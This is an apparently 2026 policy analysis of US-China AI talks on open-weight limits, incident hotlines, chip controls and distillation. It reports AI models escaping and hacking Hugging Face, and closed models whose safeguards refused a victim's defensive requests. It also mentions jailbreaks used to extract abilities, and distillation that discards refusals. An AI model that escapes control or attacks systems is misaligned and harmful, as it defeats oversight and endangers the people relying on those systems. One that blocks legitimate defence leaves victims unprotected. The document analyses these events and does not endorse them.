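### Can users put the knowledge back?

Someone who has a model's weights can train it on material that was filtered out of its original training data. In the best-known test of whether this works, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text for small models, then tried to teach it back. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than models protected by methods applied after training could. The filtering did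 not noticeably harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

Those models had about seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model the size of Kimi. But it suggests that removing data could help against a beginner who doesn't already have the dangerous information.

Hacking is a harder case. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge, and a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works, so it is easy to train a model by trial and error. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers were already fine-tuning their open models to be better at cybersecurity tasks. Someone who wanted to make K3.1 Pro more dangerous might do the same, and might raise its score above the 90.5% it got without the removal.

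If the two governments agreed on shared filters for training data, they should begin with material on biological weapons, because a filter can remove specialised knowledge that few customers need. Removing enough data to make a model bad at hacking might also make it bad at writing and repairing software.

### The case for open release

Open models are useful partly because their developers cannot take them back. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. The loss of Fable 5 in June made withdrawal a practical concern for foreign users of American models. Researchers also need the weights for some safety work.

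Openness also helps people large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without an internet connection.

In July, escaped OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that the company had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

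This is a weakness of closed models. Verifying security teams in advance would help, but a small company may not think to apply until it is under attack. The incident shows that strict safeguards can hurt the victims they are meant to protect, but one incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Delangue also has a commercial interest in open models.

Delangue also worries more broadly that a few companies and countries will control AI. Safety rules could make this worse. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies could most easily afford the extensive testing favoured by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell closed models. But publishing weights only partly spreads power, since few organisations can afford to run a model as large as Kimi, let alone train one.

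### Limits above a threshold

Most of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most capable models. The farmers' model is small enough to fit on a phone, and no sensible rule about cyberattacks or biological weapons would affect it. A shared standard could restrict open release only for models above a capability threshold.

The restriction should depend on the danger. For hacking, a delay is useful because defenders can repair software in the meantime. Z.ai has already done something similar with GLM-5.3. Axios reported in August that the company was giving the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights later.

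The two governments could turn this into a rule that a developer may publish a model that is highly capable at hacking only after defenders have had one of similar ability for six months. Counting from the release of Mythos 5 in June, this would have delayed K3.1 Pro by only about a month. Moonshot could probably accept that, though the delay would be longer if open models caught up faster. The governments would also have to decide which defenders count, because a closed model that only American companies can use does little to protect a Chinese hospital.

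For biology, a delay of a few months helps much less. A new disease has no equivalent of a software patch, and countries need years to build better surveillance and vaccine production. If a developer cannot rule out that a model would give a beginner substantial help, the safer rule is to withhold the weights until the developer has removed that ability and tested whether further training restores it. Some legitimate biologists would lose a useful tool, but they could still use a closed version after an identity check.

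A threshold that applied equally to both countries would still be politically awkward. The best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed, so it would burden Chinese companies more. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, with safety talks as the pretext.

American policy would be an obstacle too. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States has no restrictions on its own open models and that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan praised their "geostrategic value". Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two countries work together to make open models more secure, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem. Research on data removal that users can't undo would be a good place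 to start. It would let Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, and both countries could use the results.

Beijing may also be more willing to restrict hacking tools than its support for open models suggests. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that help find software flaws, according to Reuters's story on Moonshot. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure. A general model like Kimi is not obviously a malware generator, and regulators would have to decide whether publishing its weights counts as an export. If they decided it did, China could use the rule to enforce a threshold.

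### Are two countries enough?

In the Brookings essays, Zheng Lefeng calls cooperation between China and the United States "a necessary—but far from sufficient—condition" for controlling misuse. Safety arbitrage makes cooperation necessary, at least for limits on models, since attackers could turn to whichever country stayed out.

A deal between the two governments would do less to delay dangerous open models if other countries were close behind. For example, if Chinese and American open models trailed the closed frontier by six months and those from other countries by 15, stopping Chinese and American developers from publishing dangerous models would give defenders nine more months. If the other countries trailed by only seven months, defenders would gain one month, and the deal might not be worthwhile. A third supplier creates the same problem in the safeguards game, where the effect is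 measured in harm instead of time.

The number of possible suppliers is growing. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, according to Mozilla. The model isn't especially dangerous, but it shows that a country can build and publish one without an American or Chinese company. Anyone with enough computing power can also start from K3.1 Pro and train it further, for much less than Moonshot spent to build it. Each powerful model that Chinese or American companies publish therefore makes it easier for somebody else to become the third supplier.

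Zheng is right that a deal between two countries would not be enough for long. But it could be most useful at the beginning, while other developers are still well behind, so the two governments shouldn't wait for everyone else. They could use the extra months to bring in other countries. Zheng suggests that they first agree on red lines and then promote them in regional and global forums.

### China's new organisation and the United Nations

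China has started building its own coalition. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of being dominated by a few American companies.

The organisation could help spread a safety standard among countries that distrust Washington. But Beijing would struggle to use it that way, because the organisation's members have been promised wider access to AI and might not welcome limits on the models they can download. The United States is unlikely to join. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the organisation separate from the US-China talks.

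The United Nations has more members and two new bodies for AI. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss policy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from China's World Internet Conference, proposes building a global system around the UN. Zheng would have both bodies also address misuse by non-state actors and would link this to the UN's counterterrorism work.

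Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can order a developer to hold back a model. The panel could still be useful, because many governments would trust its assessment of the danger from open models more than an American test of Chinese ones. Washington and Beijing might also learn from the Global Dialogue which limits other countries would accept, but it has too many members to be a good place to negotiate the details of a hacking test.

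The Security Council has much more power, and it debated AI on 23 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and later building ways to verify compliance.

The UN Security Council has adopted a binding rule of this kind before. In 2004 it unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. A similar resolution on AI could cover suppliers in other countries without a new treaty. It could require states to make their developers test whether a model can help make biological weapons before publishing its weights. That would be more useful than a simple ban on using AI to make these weapons, which would add little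 because Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw making them by any means.

The United States and China can each veto such a resolution. American support looks unlikely after Trump's speech to the General Assembly. But a narrow resolution about terrorists would be easier for Washington to accept than a global regulator, and it would fit Zheng's plan to have the two powers agree first.

### Why developing countries fear safety rules

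Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as criticism of American chip export controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of China's organisation, so the remark also suited Beijing. But the concern is reasonable, because Project Glasswing had reached only 15 countries by July and the US government was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American users.

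Developing countries also have a lot to lose from misuse. Qi Haotian points out in the Brookings essays that many are especially exposed to cybercrime and attacks on infrastructure, and lack the regulators and police to respond. Even a small group with AI could cause serious disruption there. Qi therefore wants US-China cooperation to include technical help for these countries as well as restrictions.

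This suggests that Washington and Beijing would have to offer other governments a published threshold and access to the restricted models for defence. The threshold would let those governments see that the rule covered only a few dangerous models, and that their farmers and broadcasters could keep using the rest. Access matters even more. If the two powers asked Kenya to go without the next Kimi for six months, Kenyan hospitals and power companies would need a way to check their own systems with an equally capable model during that time. Otherwise the delay would mainly protect other countries, and Kenya would have good reason to welcome any developer willing to publish sooner.

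## How would the channel for warning each other of AI incidents work?

The incident channel is supposed to let either government warn the other quickly when something goes badly wrong with AI. Neither has said which incidents count, who will answer, what a warning must contain or what the other side must do about it. These details matter because Beijing has left American calls unanswered in several crises even though the lines worked.

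### What the governments have announced

Scott Bessent proposed the channel in September 2026 as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments agreed to it within a week, but on 3 October *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. The two countries had probably agreed to have a channel without deciding how it would work.

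In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models, but he gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Neither government appears to have published more since.

The phrase "each country's models" doesn't clearly cover modified copies used elsewhere. If a gang in a third country retrains a downloaded copy of Kimi, a Chinese model, and attacks a bank with it, it isn't obvious that China would have to warn anyone, or that it would know about the attack.

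Bessent told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological threats, so misuse would probably qualify for a warning. Deciding how serious an incident must be is harder. If the threshold is too low, important warnings could get lost among hundreds of minor ones.

The most detailed public design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This would cover a blackout but not a gang's failed attempt to cause one. They also want a warning when non-state actors steal a frontier model's weights, though that may not fit their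 definition, since a theft might endanger nobody for weeks.

They suggest that the State Department staff the channel for the US, with technical help from CAISI (the US testing centre, since renamed CAISSI), and that the Foreign Ministry staff it for China, with the CAC, the country's internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first.

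### A blackout in Ohio

Suppose a criminal gang opens an account with a Chinese AI company under a false name. The gang uses the company's closed model to break into a power company in Ohio, cuts power to 400,000 homes and demands a ransom. To hide its identity, it routes the attack through servers that Chinese state hackers have used and leaves behind pieces of their code.

American investigators find the servers and the code within hours. They remember Volt Typhoon's preparations for sabotage, so they suspect Beijing. The president might order a cyberattack on a Chinese network in return. Chinese leaders, knowing they had done nothing, would see the attack as unprovoked.

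The Chinese company can best correct the mistake because it has records of what the gang asked the model to do. The times in the table are invented.

| Step | If it goes well | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices | It spots requests about American substations and suspends the account (2 hours) | The gang splits the work into harmless-looking requests, which delays detection |
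| The company tells its government | It reports to the CAC (1 hour) | It fears punishment or bad publicity and withholds the report |
| The government sends a warning | Officials check the records and write to Washington (2 hours) | They wait for their leaders' approval, or withhold the warning because the gang has also worked for the state |
| Washington reads it | A duty officer takes it to the White House (1 hour) | Nobody is on duty, or officials disbelieve it |

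Six hours would be soon enough if the president decided on a response the next morning. Two days would not.

The main difference from earlier hotlines is that the first two steps depend on a private company. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that in arms control, the government sending a message knows about the action it describes because that government is responsible for it. With AI, the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident. Some recent hacks by AI models came to light only because companies reported them.

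Conversely, a gang could use a Californian company's model to attack a Chinese power grid. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An American company could therefore obey the law and still report too late for Washington to warn Beijing. Karson and Koh admit that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but would start building the channel anyway because better reporting could take too long to develop.

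The third step could be the slowest in China. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer" (quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

If the gang had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have any records, and the Chinese government could offer little more than a denial.

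### Would Washington believe a denial?

A denial alone should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose American officials think there is a 70% chance that Beijing ordered the attack. Beijing would certainly deny it if innocent, and would deny it, say, 95% of the time if guilty. The denial should then lower the officials' estimate only to 69%.

Suppose Beijing also sends account records that investigators can compare with the power company's own logs. If an innocent China could produce matching records 60% of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 10% of the time, the chance that Beijing was responsible falls from 69% to 27%, which is low enough that few presidents would retaliate.

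An offer of help could be stronger evidence that the Chinese government was not behind the attack. The Chinese company could send the commands its model had written, so that engineers in Ohio would know which substations to check. A guilty government could make the same offer, but it would be helping to undo its own attack. The help would also have to come quickly, because it would be weak evidence once the power was back on.

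Even a message saying only that Beijing was investigating could be useful if it came within an hour, because it would give American officials a reason to wait for the records.

### Moscow: a line that people used

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963, after urgent messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hurried mistranslation, and operators tested the line every hour.

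The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not misread the move. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose. Washington and Moscow used the hotline again in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, according to The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*.

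The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine communication. Staff are on duty day and night to exchange short messages in a fixed format, mostly notices that arms control agreements require, such as advance warning of a missile test. The fixed format leaves less to translate and argue about. The staff also get constant practice, so an urgent message would go to people who already know the procedure.

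In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. The message arrived, but a channel cannot ensure that the recipient acts on a warning.

Karson and Koh suggest an American AI centre on the same pattern, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the testing centre.

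### Beijing: calls that went unanswered

The record with China is much worse. The two countries have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

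Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) describes two more cases. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser. Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart within hours, but China refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

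The military line is slow by design. When one side asks for a call, the other has at least 48 hours to respond, though they can talk sooner.

Supporters of the AI channel often recommend routine use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), call for "a habit of talking". The military line had some routine use. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the United States, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings, but when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

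The nuclear centres exchanged notices that each side needed. The AI channel would need a similar reason for regular use, perhaps advance notice of large security tests that the other country might mistake for an attack. Routine traffic is not enough if the people on duty can't say anything, so the governments could also let duty officers acknowledge a warning and reply "under investigation" without asking anyone. That would suit the Chinese system better than expecting a junior official to improvise.

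China's reluctance to use hotlines is partly deliberate. The Associated Press reports that Chinese leaders suspect Americans of using them to escape the consequences of a provocation. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* adds that Chinese defence scholars fear that having a way to calm crises could encourage an adversary to take more risks. For AI, the worry would be that American companies could be careless with their agents because Washington could always call and describe the result as an accident.

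Beijing also sees benefits in hotlines, including a chance to signal its intentions. An expert interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) says China typically favours private, direct messages between the two governments when it is genuinely worried about escalation.

When China left American calls unanswered in 1999, 2001 and 2023, it saw itself as the injured party and had little wish to hear an explanation. In the Ohio case, China would be the one wrongly accused, so it would have good reason to call. The reverse case is more worrying. If a gang used an American model to black out Wuhan, Washington would be trying to explain itself to an angry Beijing, and China has tended not to answer such calls.

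The closest precedent in subject is the cybercrime hotline that Barack Obama and Xi agreed on in 2015. It was meant for disputes over requests for help with investigations, and there is little public evidence that it mattered in a crisis.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren consider the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea a better model. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Even so, China cancelled the maritime talks for a time after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

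### Would a warning give away secrets?

A warning can reveal how the sender learned of the incident. If American spies saw the gang at work inside the Chinese company's systems, warning Beijing would also reveal that the spies had access to those systems. Sharing the company's records could expose its customers and how it detects misuse.

Karson and Koh would make the channel voluntary and limit it to technical facts, with no exchange of intelligence and no discussion of who was responsible. A first message could give only the time, the kind of model, what it is affecting, whether the incident is continuing and whom to contact, none of which would reveal much.

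However, the account records that would make Beijing's denial believable are much more sensitive than a short notice. A sensible compromise would be to send the notice at once and then release only the records of that attack. The two governments could agree on the format beforehand, so that they would not have to negotiate over customer data during a blackout.

They would also keep clearly hostile incidents out of the channel when investigators attribute them to a state, and handle those through other mechanisms. In the Ohio case, American officials might think the attack was clearly China's and bypass the channel when they needed it most. It would be safer to let either side use the channel to send technical facts or ask a question, no matter whom it suspects.

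### What if the warning is false?

Bad information has already nearly caused a confrontation, according to unnamed sources cited in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). During an American operation in the Middle East in spring 2026, an intelligence report wrongly suggested, because of a chatbot's mistake, that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials looked more closely and found that AI had produced part of the report.

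That error arose inside the American government, but a mistaken warning from Beijing could do similar harm. A utility might shut down a working power station as a precaution. A dishonest warning could be worse, because a government behind an attack could blame a gang and gain time to continue it.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which would help with honest mistakes. AsiaOne reports that one government could use it to tell the other that an event was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option would let officials warn the other side early without claiming to know more than they do. Godek and Elmgren also propose that the two sides review each incident afterwards, which would show over time whose warnings had been accurate.

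Lies are harder to deal with, but the recipient can benefit from a warning without believing it. American officials could treat Beijing's message as a reason to recheck the evidence before retaliating. If the message turned out to be false, they could still respond a day later, and after a blackout that delay would usually do little harm.

The United States and China might have less than a day to communicate if an attack reached military networks. Jiang worries that one country's automated defences could respond to suspicious activity, and the other could mistake the response for an attack and strike back before anyone understood what had happened. No duty officer could send a message fast enough to stop that. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would therefore require a human to authorise any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, which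 would also leave time for a call.

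## Why have the talks gone no further?

The United States and China have not discussed slowing AI development or letting each other examine unreleased models because they are competing over AI. They also still have no common way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, probably because officials have spent little time on the subject and seem not to have sent anyone to the talks who could settle the technical details. Competition does not explain the lack of a common test, since neither side would lose much by adopting one.

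### The chips that Beijing won't buy

Washington sees its lead in AI as protection, because American defenders get the strongest models first, and as leverage, because a rival that is behind has more reason to negotiate. Scott Bessent has made both arguments. President Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

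Chips are the easiest part of the lead to defend. Developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, and American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the best ones. The American government bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best.

Washington then licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. At 40% of their rated speed, 75,000 H200s could take about six weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's frontier AI law applies.

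Hardly any of the chips have arrived. In July an American trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. According to AsiaOne, Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips.

Beijing objects to American chip controls, which Chinese officials describe as containment, meaning an attempt to hold the country back. It also turns away H200s. Buying them would not resolve its objection, because Chinese companies that relied on them could lose their supply whenever Washington changed its policy. Beijing's refusal also weakens Washington's leverage. The United States can't get much in return for a chip that China doesn't want, and Bessent says Trump has taken a "very firm line" against selling anything better.

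### The rule of 16 November

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in another country. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their computers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

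China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

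Beijing's complaint has some basis in the rule's text, which Johnson quotes. It says the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The rule's purpose is to slow Chinese developers, not to stop terrorists, and American officials defend that purpose as necessary for national security.

The rule could also make it harder for the two countries to agree that companies renting out computing power should check their customers, a safeguard against criminals who run open-weight models. Because the rule requires similar checks to find Chinese users, Beijing may now be suspicious of any such proposal.

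### Why officials kept chips out of the AI talks

According to CSIS, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the Beijing summit in May that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. The Biden administration had also refused to bargain over them in 2024.

Keeping AI safety separate from export controls suits Washington because it doesn't want to give up the chips that support its lead in exchange for safety measures. Congress would also make such a trade difficult, and a president who promised Beijing better chips might be unable to deliver them. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China.

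Because of the separation, the AI talks leave out the AI policy Beijing most wants to change. Beijing has kept talking anyway. In October its Commerce Ministry condemned new American measures against Chinese AI companies and, in the same statement, urged Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead despite the November rule. The dispute over chips has limited the agenda without ending the talks, though Beijing could still leave them.

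### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but American developers' terms generally forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models.

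Anthropic says DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could make each account look like an ordinary busy customer's.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind. The groups allegedly used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to extract the models' abilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build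 Kimi K3. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

The best public evidence that training Chinese models on American models' output is widespread comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other records, and found increasingly sophisticated methods. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, links the practice to the shortage of chips. The documents don't prove that any particular company broke the rules, or show how much of Kimi's ability came from Fable.

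In China, an analysis from Fudan University describes the accusations as "a new round of technology controls", prompted by American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. China's Commerce Ministry credits the industry's success to long-term research and investment.

Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can copy some abilities and develop others itself. Washington could also sincerely object to the copying and still welcome a reason to restrict a competitor.

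Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A company that collects millions of a model's useful answers to train a copy can discard the refusals, and it has no access to the filters around the original. The copy may then help people the original would have refused. A shared standard could reduce this danger by requiring the copy to have its own safeguards, whatever its origin.

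The dispute does more damage to proposals for sharing information about malicious users. American companies catch ransomware gangs and distillation campaigns with some of the same tools, such as searches for groups of accounts that behave alike. A company that told Moonshot how it had caught a gang might also teach Moonshot how to avoid detection. Chinese developers, in turn, worry that telling American officials how they trained and tested a model might reveal which chips they used and invite sanctions.

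Such sanctions are a real possibility. In October the United States imposed them on five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee approved a bill in April that would also authorise sanctions for distillation.

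### Hacking accusations in both directions

The two governments also accuse each other of hacking. The two worst American grievances are Volt Typhoon, the intrusions that seemed to prepare for sabotage, and Salt Typhoon, in which hackers linked to Beijing broke into telecoms networks and may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. US intelligence agencies call China the "most active and persistent cyber threat", according to CSIS. Beijing denies such allegations and makes its own, as Xi did when Trump raised the subject in May.

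Neither president seems to have denied that his country spies, so a promise not to hack each other's infrastructure is unlikely. Limits on public models are easier to agree on because they would not restrict either country's intelligence agencies.

American officials have to explain why they are discussing cybersecurity with a government whose hackers may still be inside American power and water networks. They can argue that criminals are a separate danger, but each newly discovered intrusion makes that argument less persuasive at home, even if the intrusion has nothing to do with the talks.

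### Is safety talk a way to slow the other side down?

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down as a precaution. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the industry's proposal as fearmongering.

A country in second place has reason to be suspicious of a pause. If Chinese developers are four months behind and both countries pause for a year, the Chinese will still be four months behind when the pause ends. An equal pause would protect the American lead during a year in which China might have caught up. Amodei gave China further reason for suspicion by warning at the same time that Chinese companies might pull ahead, which he said would create a national security risk.

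Americans have the opposite fear. The United States could lose its four-month lead if it slows down and China secretly doesn't. Trump has concluded that his country should avoid any new limits. As Xi arrived at the White House in September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Both suspicions are reasonable when the subject is the speed of development, but much less so when it is DNA screening or refusals to help with weapons. Training a model to refuse such requests barely delays a company's next release.

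### Trump, Bessent and the new Congress

Bessent has proposed exchanging best practices for testing, while the US president publicly opposes regulation. These positions are compatible as long as the exchange stays voluntary, but they would conflict if China agreed to require a test by law and asked the United States to do the same.

Bessent also doesn't control the Commerce Department, which handles export controls and houses CAISI, the American testing centre. In November he publicly criticised the department for acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump said he understood both sides, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Because the man leading the AI talks had wanted tougher action on chips than the department in charge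 of them, Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder whether he spoke for the administration.

The Democrats won the November midterm elections and will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They are probably more willing than Trump to regulate AI developers. A federal law that required tests for dangerous capabilities would give American negotiators binding requirements to compare with China's rules. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

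Congress is likely to make compromise on chips harder. Lawmakers in both parties want tighter controls, and House Democrats are seeking records on the Megaspeed case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The election also gives Trump a reason to put other issues, such as farm trade, ahead of AI. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that a deal could help Trump in agricultural states. Farmers would notice a large soybean order within months, but few voters would notice a common method for testing models, even if it prevented an attack.

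### Caution and speed in Beijing

Xi sounds more cautious than Trump, and in Shenzhen he called on the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

His government is also trying to spread AI through the economy as fast as it can. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials and companies have targets like these to meet, while most of China's guidance on catastrophic risks is voluntary.

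Chinese officials say that development and security matter equally. The two can conflict, for instance when a safety test delays a product or a developer has to withhold a model's weights. It is unclear from Xi's statements which he would choose, because he can call for safety in general without giving up any development. Better evidence would be a binding Chinese test of whether models can help users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Beijing could introduce one without waiting for Washington, and American officials would then find it harder to dismiss Chinese concern as diplomacy.

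### The wrong people and too little time

Some obstacles come from how the two governments have run the talks. Public accounts name Bessent, Greer and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who deal mainly with economics and trade, but no specialist in testing AI models. Technical staff may have attended without publicity. If they didn't, the delegations could have agreed that testing is important but would have struggled to settle how many runs a test needs or what a control group may use.

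Economic officials do have one advantage over the diplomats who led the Geneva talks, because they have access to the presidents and can get a decision. It would probably be best for Bessent and He to set the aims and for a standing group of testers to work out the details between their meetings.

Summits are a poor substitute for such a group. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour, and Ng lists trade, farm purchases, Iran and oil shipments among the subjects Trump raised in his opening remarks. Interpretation took up part of that hour, so AI can't have received more than a few minutes. After the May summit, CSIS similarly argued that meetings focused on "optics over substance" are badly suited to technical disputes.

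The officials may also mean different things by "AI safety". The usual Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (stopping enemies). China's binding AI rules apply it largely to content, so a Chinese official could present a test for politically harmful answers as a safety measure. Many American researchers use "safety" to mean keeping AI under human control, while the Trump administration prefers to talk about security. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

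This would be a serious problem if the two sides were writing a general treaty on AI safety, but they can avoid most of it by naming the specific harm they want to prevent. The question "Does this model help a beginner grow a dangerous virus?" means the same in both languages, or close enough for experts to work with.

### The case against talking

A sceptic can point out that leaders have discussed AI at three summits this year without limiting any models. Symbolic results can do harm, because the public will put less pressure on the two governments to deal with the problem if it believes they already have.

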